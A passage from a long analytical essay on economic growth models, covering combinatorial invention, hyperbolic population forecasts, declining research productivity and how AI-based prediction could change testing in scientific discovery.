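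Delay alone can matter. If the wait from AD 1 is 2,000 years and nothing is lost, lowering P by a tenth adds about 220 years, which is longer than the gap between Britain's industrial revolution and those of most countries that followed. A modest difference in institutions could therefore determine which country industrialises first. Historians of the industrial revolution mostly want to explain delays of this size.

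Diamond adds that sufficiently bad institutions could reduce P to zero. If technologies are never lost, this would halt progress but not reverse it, so takeoff would fail only if P stayed at zero everywhere forever. But if technologies can be lost, a long period of low P could wipe out the stock. Diamond gives two examples of useful technologies that were lost: Tasmanians lost the ability to build boats after rising seas cut them off from Australia, and Europeans in the early Middle Ages lost the recipe for high-quality Roman concrete.

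He also points out that China had more advanced technology and far more people than England in the year 1000. If the two regions had been isolated and had the same P, even a small Chinese lead should have led China to take off well before England. When growth is proportional to M⁴, a region with 10% more goods reaches takeoff in 25% less time. If England was 800 years from takeoff in the year 1000, a 10% lead would have put China about 600 years away.

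As Koppl and colleagues suggest, chance could reverse such a lead, but this is less likely when there are more goods. In a random version of the model that starts with 50 goods in AD 1 and takes 2,000 years on average to explode, the date of the explosion has a standard deviation of about 300 years. With 1,000 goods and P lowered to keep the same average, the standard deviation is only about 70 years. The fitted model has so few goods that it makes history look much more accidental than it would with a realistic number.

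The two Koreas are a harder case for the theory. They had the same language, history and technology when they were divided in 1945, but the South is now much richer and more inventive. The equation fits this only if P has been higher in the South. P would then stand for differences in property rights, openness to trade and much else, which would be the real explanation.

The 2023 book concedes that weak property rights held back innovation in medieval China, and describes its assumption of favourable institutions as a first approximation. *Institutional diversity and innovative recombination*, a response to the book, argues that institutions affect both how often people recombine things and which combinations they make. This is compatible with invention by combination. But if P varies between countries and centuries, explaining the timing of takeoff requires explaining P, which again requires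 special causes.

### Inventors who gave up

Diamond relies on individual stories as evidence about entrepreneurs. Moses Farmer lit his home with battery-powered electric lamps for several years and then abandoned the system. John Fitch ran a steamboat on the Delaware River for a summer but could not raise the money to continue. Thomas Edison later succeeded with electric light and Robert Fulton with steamboats, partly because they were better at business.

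These cases show that a new combination can work without coming into general use. The 2018 paper allows for this by counting only goods worth producing, so its P includes commercial success as well as invention. But Diamond's stories are weaker evidence that the overall pace depends on exceptional people. Fitch failed and steamboats came into use anyway, as Ogburn would have expected from his long list of independent inventions.

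Diamond also doubts that the number of kinds of goods is a reasonable measure of technology. The assembly line let Henry Ford make far more cars without making more kinds of car. One could count the assembly line as an item, but then M would no longer be a count of goods, and it would be even less clear how to measure it.

His own explanation is that technology flourishes with secure property rights, low taxes, limited regulation and respect for inventors. He tests this less strictly than he tests the TAP equation. For example, he notes that the US patent office received about 601,000 applications in 2024 and the European Patent Office only 199,000, although Europe has more people. But many applications to the US office come from abroad, and European inventors can also apply to national offices.

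### Other explanations of the takeoff

Economic historians disagree about why Britain industrialised first. Joel Mokyr emphasises knowledge, arguing that the Enlightenment encouraged people to study nature for practical ends and brought those who understood how things worked into contact with those who made them. Robert Allen emphasises Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which he argues made it profitable to replace workers with fuel-burning machines there before it was elsewhere.

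Either account could describe what raised P in Britain, so both are compatible with combination. Mokyr and Allen disagree with Koppl and colleagues about what needs explaining. They try to explain why one country industrialized at a particular time, while the TAP equation is meant to explain why technology improved slowly for tens of thousands of years and then rapidly. An accident of British wages cannot easily explain the long period of slow improvement, and the equation does not show why the jenny, an early spinning machine, caught on in Lancashire before it did in France.

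Unified growth theory covers both the long stagnation and the growth that followed. In Oded Galor and David Weil's model, the economy's own dynamics end the stagnation. While technology improves slowly, people use extra output to raise more children. Faster progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Population growth then slows, while incomes keep rising.

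Koppl and colleagues object that such theories leave the link between research and new technology vague, and assume deliberate investment where early people mostly tinkered. The objection is reasonable, but their own TAP model takes population from data and, as they acknowledge, does not explain why people began to have fewer children.

Michael Kremer's population model, published in 1993, is closer to theirs mathematically. It has two assumptions. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so technology grows faster when there are more people. Better technology feeds more people, and population rises until incomes are back at subsistence. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself:

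dN/dt = c × N²

This is the equation for growth from pairs, with the number of people in place of the number of goods. Kremer's model doesn't include combination, and it blows up because a larger population has more inventors. We therefore cannot tell from a steep rise in output after a long plateau whether combinations or additional inventors caused it.

Kremer found a better test in regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, technology was most advanced in the Old World, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Their order by size is the same, as his model predicts. The TAP equation could give the same order if larger regions started with more kinds of tools, but it does not directly predict that order.

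Acceleration in Kremer's model ends once higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children, whereas the combinations in the TAP equation keep multiplying whatever the birth rate does. The growth rate of world population has been falling since about 1970, so Kremer's model can explain why the world economy did not blow up.

### How much the ancient data can show

Kremer's equation predicts that growth accelerated throughout history, not only after 1700. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for this earlier acceleration and found very little support for it. Growth rose around the industrial revolution, but the data fit a single jump at least as well as a continuous rise.

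He also found that most of the early data are extremely unreliable. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Many other series rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so their figures are a poor independent check on economic growth.

Small errors can change the conclusion. The table uses a population of 4.5 million in 10,000 BC and 450 million in 1500, with two possible figures for AD 1.

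| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth before AD 1 | Yearly growth from AD 1 to 1500 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 170 million | 0.036% | 0.065% |
| 255 million | 0.040% | 0.038% |

Growth almost doubles after AD 1 with the first figure, but the acceleration disappears with the second, which is 50% higher. Nobody knows the population of the ancient world accurately enough to choose between the two figures with confidence.

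Defenders of continuous acceleration reply that bad data cannot count against their view either. A long comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that a history of separate jumps needs more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve, and that the more reliable data since 1500 do show acceleration. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit for continuous acceleration. Another comment on Garfinkel's essay points out that growth can still lead to a blow-up if its rate rises less than proportionally to output, and estimates that since 10,000 BC the rate has risen roughly as output to the power 0.55.

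Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits different periods of the long population record separately. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BC, then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700. If the second trend had continued, there would now be about 0.8 billion people, and the fitted curve would go to infinity in 3130. Instead, the speed of growth quadrupled near 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

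A sudden quadrupling is hard to explain with a theory in which the underlying process stays the same. It does not refute Koppl and colleagues, because their equation describes goods, not population, and allows a sharper bend than growth from pairs. Fitting separate curves to separate periods also makes a break easier to find. Still, the population record gives no particular reason to prefer a single unchanging process.

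### Blow-up dates that keep moving

The best-known date comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained approximately

N = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99

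"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a curve to past world population that becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. 13 November was also the birthday of its first author, Heinz von Foerster. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not really believe the population would become infinite.

The forecast did well for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Population then quickly fell behind. The formula gives about 54 billion people for the middle of 2023, but the actual number was 8.06 billion. By then, population was growing by less than 1% a year.

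In hyperbolic growth of this kind, the time left before the blow-up is one divided by the current growth rate, so the predicted date moves later when growth slows. Around 1970, when population was growing by about 2% a year, the blow-up seemed to be 50 years away, in about 2020. At the recent rate of roughly 75 million people a year, which is below 1%, it would be more than a century away. A fit to the whole record changes more slowly because it includes the older data, which imply the earlier date.

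Von Foerster and colleagues thought the forecast would become more reliable as the date approached. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population data of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* misreports these figures as the number of years each ruler would have expected to wait for doomsday. Charlemagne would have forecast a date more than a thousand years ahead, with an error of up to 300 years.

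The shrinking errors are less reassuring than they look because they measure how closely each forecast would have agreed with the date calculated in 1960, which was itself wrong. More data can give a more precise date for a curve's blow-up without making the world any more likely to keep following the curve.

Later fits illustrate this:

| Fit | Data | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---:|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 1–1958 | 2026 |
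| Yakovenko | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | Population, 1000–2020 | 2084 |
| *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | World output, 700–2018 | 2048 |

Yakovenko does not expect the blow-up. Population has been below the hyperbola since 2000, and a modified curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. That peak also looks doubtful, because population would have passed 8.23 billion in late 2025 if it kept growing by 75 million a year after the middle of 2023.

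*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* gives a margin of only 0.6 years for its date of 2084. This margin assumes that a hyperbola is the right curve and that it passes exactly through the 2020 population. The fitted curve implies growth of about 120 million people a year, compared with the observed 75 million, although the paper describes the two as in line.

The paper derives the hyperbola from the TAP equation by letting only pairs succeed, on the grounds that reproduction takes two people. But doubling a population does not normally double the number of children each couple has. If that number stays the same, births are proportional to population and growth is exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires something else that raises the growth rate as the population gets larger, such as the inventions in Kremer's model.

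The fit to world output has more basic problems. The paper puts output in 2018 at $3.4 quadrillion, or about $440,000 per person, which is far too high. If every figure in the series were too large by the same factor, the blow-up date would not change, but an error that varied over time could move it. The paper also checks the fit by comparing the model's growth with the world economy's roughly 3% a year. It calculates growth of about 3.6% for the model but leaves out a factor of two, so the curve that reaches infinity in 2048 was actually growing by 7.2% a year in 2018.

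## Why ideas can get harder to find while combinations multiply

World output has not grown explosively, even though every new technology adds to the number of possible combinations. By one common measure, research has also become less effective, because it takes more and more researchers to keep an economy growing at the same rate. That measure compares researchers with percentage growth, whereas the TAP equation counts new items. Inventors could therefore have more combinations to try than ever, and even produce more inventions, while each invention adds a smaller percentage to what people can already do.

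### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers. If a million researchers produce 2% growth a year and two million later produce the same growth, research productivity has halved.

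Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on corn and soybean seeds rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, without a comparable rise in yield growth. Across the US economy, the number of effective researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen about 41-fold, so growth has fallen by a little under half. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) restates the trend as a halving of research productivity every 13 years, which means research effort must double over the same period to keep growth steady.

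Medicine has seen some of the steepest declines. According to Scannell, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. It has since risen modestly. Bloom and colleagues find a smaller decline, about fivefold from 1970 to 2014, partly because they start later and divide spending by wages, which have risen faster than prices.

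The numbers are not very controversial. Nintil points to a follow-up study by Böing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the US, and Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement about what the data show. People disagree mainly about what the decline means.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. If chip density doubles every two years for 40 years, it rises about a million-fold. If the number of researchers grows 18-fold over the same period, percentage growth per researcher falls by a factor of 18, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as much density per year as before. Percentages make sense for living standards, since we usually describe economic growth that way. But a falling percentage per researcher does not by itself mean that researchers have fewer good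 ideas.

### Whether growth or ideas became scarce

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) matches patents to every US private-sector firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. The data show the usual puzzle that research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. It fell only among firms listed on the stock market, which earlier studies often relied on, and even those firms produced more breakthrough patents per dollar.

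Scannell warns of the same problem in drug research, where a sample of obvious companies will tend to become less productive even if the industry does not. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents also fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, so a study limited to manufacturers would now miss most such patents.

Fort and colleagues also looked at how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it could expect about 39% more. Both increases are well below 100%, so returns still diminish within a firm, but less than they used to.

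Finally, the researchers compared each firm's patents with its later growth. Sales per worker grew faster at firms whose stock of patents grew faster, and this link did not weaken. The part of growth that patents did not account for fell, especially after 2002. Regulation or changes in competition could explain the fall. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

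This is good evidence that American firms still turn research into patents as well as they did, but weaker evidence about ideas in general because, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, many ideas are never patented. A patent that helps a firm take customers from a rival also raises the firm's sales per worker without adding much to the whole economy. Fort and colleagues mention that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, in which case part of the problem would still lie with ideas.

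Who becomes a researcher may matter too. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls because people less suited to research move into it as the profession expands. That decline would stop once the share of researchers stopped rising.

### Too many ideas to develop

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) built combination into an economic growth model without getting an explosion. Weitzman compared research to plant breeding, where breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones, which they can then cross again. The number of possible crosses soon grows faster than any exponential. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is how quickly people can develop potential ideas into usable ones.

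In a simplified version, each idea adds one unit to yearly output, society spends a fifth of its output on development, and developing a pair of old ideas into a new one costs ten units. With 100 ideas, society spends 20 units and gets two new ideas, which is 2% growth. With 1,000 ideas, it spends 200 units and gets 20 new ones, which is still 2%. Halving the cost of development would double the growth rate, but the increase in possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500 does not change it.

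The one-fifth share of output is an assumption here. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends Weitzman's model so that the economy chooses how much to spend on research.

The example explains why combinations need not cause an explosion, but it doesn't explain the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. If the population is constant, wages rise tenfold along with output, so the higher spending pays for the same number of researchers. Those researchers still produce 2% growth, so research productivity stays the same.

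The result changes if development needs people's time instead of goods. If a fixed number of researchers develops two ideas a year, the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year when there are 100 ideas and by 0.2% when there are 1,000. Research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, has then fallen tenfold even though no single idea has become harder to develop. Keeping growth at 2% would take ten times as many researchers.

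### The best of 2^N recipes

In Weitzman's model, the number of combinations is so large that it does not affect the result. Charles Jones, who also worked on the study with Bloom, finds this disappointing. His *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) makes the number matter again by considering how good the best combination is.

Jones treats each idea as a recipe that can use any subset of N ingredients, which gives 2^N possible recipes. Each recipe's quality is drawn at random from the same distribution, and people use only the best recipe found so far. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to such counts on the grounds that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. The model allows for this objection, since nearly all the recipes can be bad.

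Everything then depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as quality rises. Suppose that the share of recipes with a quality above z is e^(−z). This is an exponential tail. Among K recipes, about K × e^(−z) are better than z. The best recipe should be near the point where this number falls to one:

K × e^(−z) = 1, so z = ln K

With K = 2^N, this gives z = N × ln 2, or about 0.69 × N. One more ingredient doubles the number of recipes, but recipes that are 0.69 points better are only half as common, so the best one improves by just 0.69 points. The quality of the best recipe therefore grows linearly with the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially over time, so does the best recipe's quality.

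The table compares this tail with those of two other distributions. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has a thinner tail, so excellent recipes are rarer. The Pareto distribution has a fatter tail, and in this example a recipe twice as good is always 1,024 times rarer.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Best, normal tail | Best, exponential tail | Best, Pareto tail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2 |
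| 20 | 1 million | 4.8 | 13.9 | 4 |
| 40 | 10^12 | 7.0 | 27.7 | 16 |
| 80 | 10^24 | 10.2 | 55.5 | 256 |
| 160 | 10^48 | 14.6 | 110.9 | 65,536 |

If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, each row comes about 35 years after the one before. The exponential column doubles from row to row, so quality also grows by 2% a year. The normal column eventually grows by about 1% a year. Each value in the Pareto column is the square of the one before, so its growth rate keeps rising, but quality stays finite at every date because N does.

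Tails thinner than Pareto's can also cause acceleration. If the logarithm of quality follows the bell curve, the quality of the best recipe rises from about 22 with ten ingredients to about 2.3 million with 160. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, is at the other extreme. Its tail is so thin that doubling the number of ingredients adds only a fixed amount to the quality of the best recipe, and even an explosion of combinations gives linear growth.

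Jones presents the result as a way to avoid a strong assumption. In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, researchers test an exponentially growing number of ideas, and growth is exponential only if the tail is Pareto. In Jones's model, an ordinary bell curve is enough. However, if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a Pareto tail. Jones therefore has to assume that quality itself has a thin tail, and not just its logarithm. That is a substantial assumption too, and we can't tell by common sense whether quality has a thin tail or only its logarithm does.

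### What keeps the ingredients from exploding

Even with a thin tail, the best recipe would blow up under the TAP equation, because it would improve in proportion to M, which itself blows up. Jones avoids this by letting researchers determine how fast N grows. A new idea can become an ingredient, but only after somebody has evaluated the recipes it makes possible.

Suppose 1,000 researchers can evaluate two new ingredients a year. With 100 ingredients, that is 2% growth. With 200, it is 1%, and getting back to 2% takes 2,000 researchers. Research productivity therefore halves whenever the number of ingredients doubles, much as in the version of Weitzman's model that depends on people's time. If the number of researchers stopped rising, the number of ingredients would grow linearly and its percentage growth would fall toward zero.

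The effect of growth in N on quality also depends on the tail. If the share of recipes better than z falls as e^(−z^β), the quality of the best recipe grows at N's growth rate divided by β. If research effort doubles every 13 years and growth is 2%, β has to be about 2.7, which makes the tail slightly thinner than the bell curve's. Choosing β to fit these figures shows that the model can match the data, but it doesn't test the model. Jones also lets each new ingredient make the next one easier or harder to evaluate, and changing the size of that effect would change the β needed to fit the data.

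A more obvious difficulty is the number of recipes. Adding an 81st ingredient creates about 10^24 new ones, far more than anyone could test. If each researcher can test only a fixed number of recipes, as in the workshop with limited testing capacity, growth depends on how many recipes people have tested in total.

| Recipes tested so far | Best recipe, exponential tail | Best recipe, Pareto tail |
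|---|---|---|
| Grow linearly | Grows as the logarithm of time | Grows as a power of time |
| Grow exponentially | Grows linearly | Grows exponentially |
| Grow as 2^N, with N growing exponentially | Grows exponentially | Grows faster than exponentially |

Kortum's model is in the right-hand column of the second row and Jones's is in the middle column of the third. With a real limit on testing, Jones's economy would move up a row and its growth rate would fall towards zero.

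Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most bad recipes at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. But they can do this only if similar recipes tend to be about equally good, and the model treats every recipe as an independent draw. Jones leaves such correlations to later work.

Finding better recipes might be easier when the qualities of different recipes are related. In a simple case, each of N ingredients adds or subtracts a fixed amount of quality, whatever it is combined with. The best recipe then contains every ingredient that helps, and its quality rises in proportion to N. Researchers have to test only N ingredients instead of 2^N recipes. Real technologies lie somewhere between this case and one in which the quality of each recipe is completely independent of the others.

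### Patents as a test of the models

The two models differ in how many improvements they predict. The Kth independent draw has a one in K chance of setting a record, so the number of improvements per year is the number of new recipes divided by the total. When the total grows exponentially, as Kortum assumed, this ratio is constant. In Jones's model it equals about 0.69 times the number of new ingredients, so it rises as research expands.

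Kortum pointed out that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, even though the number of researchers grew. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, including 186,000 to US inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this increase would imply about eight times as much economic growth, which has not happened.

Changes in patent law could account for some of the rise, so Jones also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their yearly number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* says breakthrough patents are now well below their peak. Both findings can be true if the peak came near the end of Jones's series. Jones finds steadier growth within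 technology classes. Between 1950 and 1990, the number of patents rose in 121 classes and fell in only eight. Academic publications have also grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970.

On balance this favours Jones over Kortum, at least for patents. Publications are weaker evidence because most papers don't measurably improve on the best existing technology.

The results of Fort and colleagues fit Jones's model well. In the model, each patent brings a smaller percentage improvement than the last, but a 1% increase in the total stock of patents always brings the same percentage improvement, so we would expect a steady link between growth in patent stocks and growth in productivity. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it can then fall while patents per researcher hold steady or rise. The comparison is loose, though, because Fort and colleagues studied differences among firms and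 Jones models a whole economy.

Profits are harder for Jones to explain. With an exponential tail, the best recipe is on average one point better than the second best, however many recipes there are. That gap is about 14% of the best recipe's quality with ten ingredients and under 2% with 80. If a firm's markup over its costs depends on its lead over the next best firm, markups should shrink towards zero as ingredients are added, and so should the reward for inventing. Jones accepts that this does not match the facts and calls for a richer theory of markups.

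### The burden of knowledge

Neither model includes much about the researchers themselves, who must learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones, a different economist, called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. As knowledge grows, people can study longer or specialise more narrowly. Fort and colleagues note that he found evidence of both, since inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams.

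Longer study can explain only a small part of the decline in research productivity. Someone who starts inventing at 35 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses a quarter of a 40-year career, but Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold decline. Most of the decline would have to come from specialisation.

A specialist who understands 50 components can think of 1,225 pairs. In an economy with 1,000 components, those are about one in 400 of the possible pairs. With 10,000 components, the same 1,225 pairs are about one in 40,000. The number of pairs that at least one specialist can consider therefore grows only as fast as the number of specialists, which limits testing much as a shortage of workshops would.

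Teams relax this limit. Two specialists with no knowledge in common can consider 4,950 pairs between them, or 2,475 each. But they have to understand each other well enough to recognise a good pair. Charles Jones suggests that teams may have grown for this reason, since the number of technologies combined in each patent has also been rising.

The burden of knowledge should be lightest in a new field, where there is little to learn. That is roughly what Benjamin Jones found, but fields could also slow down as they mature because people make the easiest discoveries first. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by looking for cases where a new theory or tool makes much of the old training unnecessary. If research productivity then recovered, the burden of knowledge had probably been holding it back.

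### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Researchers also dispute whether new work replaces old work as often as it once did. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using an index that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores highly if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

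The index is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper minus the number that cite both it and its references, all divided by the number of later papers that cite any of them. If six papers cite only the new paper, three cite both, and 11 cite only its references, the index is (6 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.15.

Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. Two of the six later papers might then cite something on that list, and another 20 papers might cite works on it but not the paper itself. The score becomes (4 − 5) ÷ 40, slightly below zero, although the discovery has not changed. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, so some critics attribute part of the decline to citation habits.

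Other critics, led by Vincent Holst, argued that missing references in the data account for most of the measured decline. If a database has no references for a paper, every later paper that cites it counts as citing that paper and none of its sources, so the paper gets the highest possible score. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the gaps.

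Even a real decline would be poor evidence that people are running out of combinations. When an invention combines two older technologies and leaves both in use, later work that cites the invention will often cite them too, which lowers its score. If inventors increasingly built on existing components, as combinatorial models assume, the index could fall even if inventions remained as useful as before or became more useful.

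### Which records could separate the explanations

Research productivity is roughly the product of three numbers: how many candidates a researcher tests, how often a candidate is an improvement, and the percentage gain from each improvement. The explanations differ in which of these numbers falls.

| Explanation | Tests per researcher | Improvements per test | Gain per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
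| Weitzman, if development takes people's time | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Kortum | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| Jones | Rises very fast | Falls equally fast | Falls |
| Burden of knowledge | Falls | Steady | Steady |

The row for Jones assumes that evaluating an ingredient takes the same effort however many there are already.

Patent counts combine the first two columns, so they can't distinguish Weitzman from Jones. They also leave out failures. Fields also seem to differ. New drugs per dollar of research have fallen enormously, while patents per dollar have risen. The fall in new drugs fits Kortum or the burden of knowledge better than Jones, but stricter requirements for drug trials could also produce it by making each test more expensive.

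Plant breeders, whose work gave Weitzman his analogy, may have better records. A breeding station can record how many crosses it made, what each one cost, and how each performed, including those it discarded. Researchers could see the shape of the tail directly from the yields of the failed crosses, which they can't do from a count of successful inventions. If crosses became more expensive but the chance and size of improvement stayed the same, the problem would be the cost of testing. If costs stayed the same but each new record beat the last by a smaller percentage, better varieties would have become harder to find.

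## How AI would change the terms of these models

AI could affect how many candidates people test, how often a test succeeds and how much each success adds. It could also become a component of new inventions. The success rate in the TAP equation, α, hides some of these differences because it doesn't separate testing from success. It is clearer to write

new items per year = tests per year × share of tests that succeed

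The table shows what AI would change in each case.

| What AI does | What changes | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes more candidates | The queue of untested candidates | None while testing is the limit |
| Predicts better which will work | The share of tests that succeed | Faster, usually with the same shape |
| Makes tests cheaper, once | The number of tests | Faster, with the same shape |
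| Makes testing capacity grow with variety | How the number of tests depends on M | A new shape |
| Becomes a component | M itself | An explosion comes sooner |

If pairs alone produce new items, tripling α cuts the wait for the blow-up to a third but leaves the curve otherwise the same. If the number of tests a year is fixed, better prediction makes variety grow faster, but still in a straight line. Prediction could change the shape of the curve if it kept the success rate from falling as variety grows, but only for a while, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

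Adding AI as one more component has little effect by itself. In a stock of 1,000 items, it adds 1,000 possible pairs to the original 499,500, an increase of 0.2%. But AI may combine with far more things than most inventions do. If combining it with each existing item eventually produced one new product, the stock would double and the remaining wait for the blow-up would halve.

### AI as a guide to useful combinations

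Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, treat AI as a tool for predicting which combinations of ideas will be useful. In their model, each researcher knows only part of the stock of ideas, and the share shrinks as the stock grows. Suppose a researcher knows the square root of the total. With 100 ideas in the stock, that is ten ideas, which form 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. If Z is the number of combinations, each researcher's yearly discoveries are

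β × (Z^θ − 1) ÷ θ

Here β sets the overall pace and θ measures how well researchers can search a large space. When θ is 1, discoveries are roughly proportional to the number of combinations, as in the TAP equation. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes β × ln Z, and discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of ideas a researcher knows. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to changing one part of a known combination at a time. The table shows the results when β is 1.

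| Stock of ideas | Ideas a researcher knows | Discoveries, θ = 0 | Discoveries, θ = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 | 30 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 34.7 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 69.3 | 10,230 |

When θ is zero and the number of researchers is fixed, percentage growth falls tenfold from the first row to the last. When θ is 0.1, it falls slightly at first and then rises about tenfold.

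Agrawal and colleagues assume that a new AI tool raises θ for a time, but that the number of combinations eventually grows too large for any tool and θ returns to zero. Under these assumptions, AI speeds up discovery without changing the long-run growth rate. Tools that help researchers find existing knowledge have a more lasting effect. If the population grows by 1% a year and researchers never duplicate one another's work, long-run growth is 1% divided by (1 − 0.5), or 2% a year, where 0.5 is the exponent of the square root. If such tools raised that exponent to 0.6, growth would still be exponential, but at 2.5% a year.

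If θ instead stays above zero, however slightly, the growth rate eventually rises without limit, and the equation's solution reaches infinity at a finite date. The economists exclude this case because it would break their model. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, remark that it is "trivial to produce explosive growth rates in models of combinatorial search".

The explosion therefore depends on an assumption about what happens to θ in the very long run, which nobody has measured. The 2019 model also leaves out testing. In the table's right-hand column, a researcher makes about 1,000 times as many discoveries in the last row as in the first, and would have to test at least one candidate for each discovery.

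### Ranking candidates before testing them

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later added costly tests in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), where an innovator uses a predictive model to rank candidates by their chance of success. The innovator tests them in order and stops after the first success, or when the next candidate's chance is too low to justify the cost.

If a new drug is worth 100 times as much as a test costs, a candidate is worth testing when it has at least a 1% chance of working. The table compares two invented sets of predictions, one from existing theory and one from AI. In both sets, every candidate not counted in the table has less than a 1% chance.

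| Predictions | Candidates worth testing | Chance that each works | Chance of finding a drug | Average number of tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theory | 100 | 1.5% | 78% | 52 |
| AI | 10 | 20% | 89% | 4.5 |

In this example, AI makes success more likely with less than a tenth of the testing. Better prediction can also increase testing. If theory gave every candidate a 0.5% chance of success, nobody would test them. If an AI model then identified 50 candidates with a 3% chance, those 50 would be worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and testing capacity are complements, so each makes investment in the other more worthwhile.

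Faster tests also change how people search. If a trial takes five years, testing ten drugs one at a time could take 50 years, so a company may run the trials together and pay for all ten. If a test takes a day, the company can test one drug at a time and stop as soon as one works. Fast tests therefore make "self-driving" laboratories attractive, where AI chooses an experiment, a robot performs it, and AI uses the result to choose the next one. Such a laboratory might test an unpromising candidate because the result would improve later predictions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar choice between refining existing knowledge and exploring further from it.

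The 2023 model cannot produce a technological explosion, because the innovator searches a fixed set of designs and a successful drug never becomes a component of the next one.

### A thousand times as many proposals

Suppose chemists propose 1,000 molecules a year, 1% of which would work, and their laboratory can test 100. If they pick the 100 at random, they find an average of one that works each year. Now suppose AI increases the number of proposals a thousandfold without changing the share that would work, while testing capacity only doubles.

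| Case | Proposals | Tests | Tests that succeed | Successes a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| More proposals, random choice | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| More proposals, good ranking | 1,000,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| More proposals, perfect ranking | 1,000,000 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Original proposals, perfect ranking | 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |

If the laboratory chooses proposals at random, its successes only double, entirely because it runs more tests. It now tests one proposal in 5,000 instead of one in ten. The extra proposals help only if AI can also rank them. Ranking the original 1,000 could yield at most ten successes, because only ten of those molecules worked.

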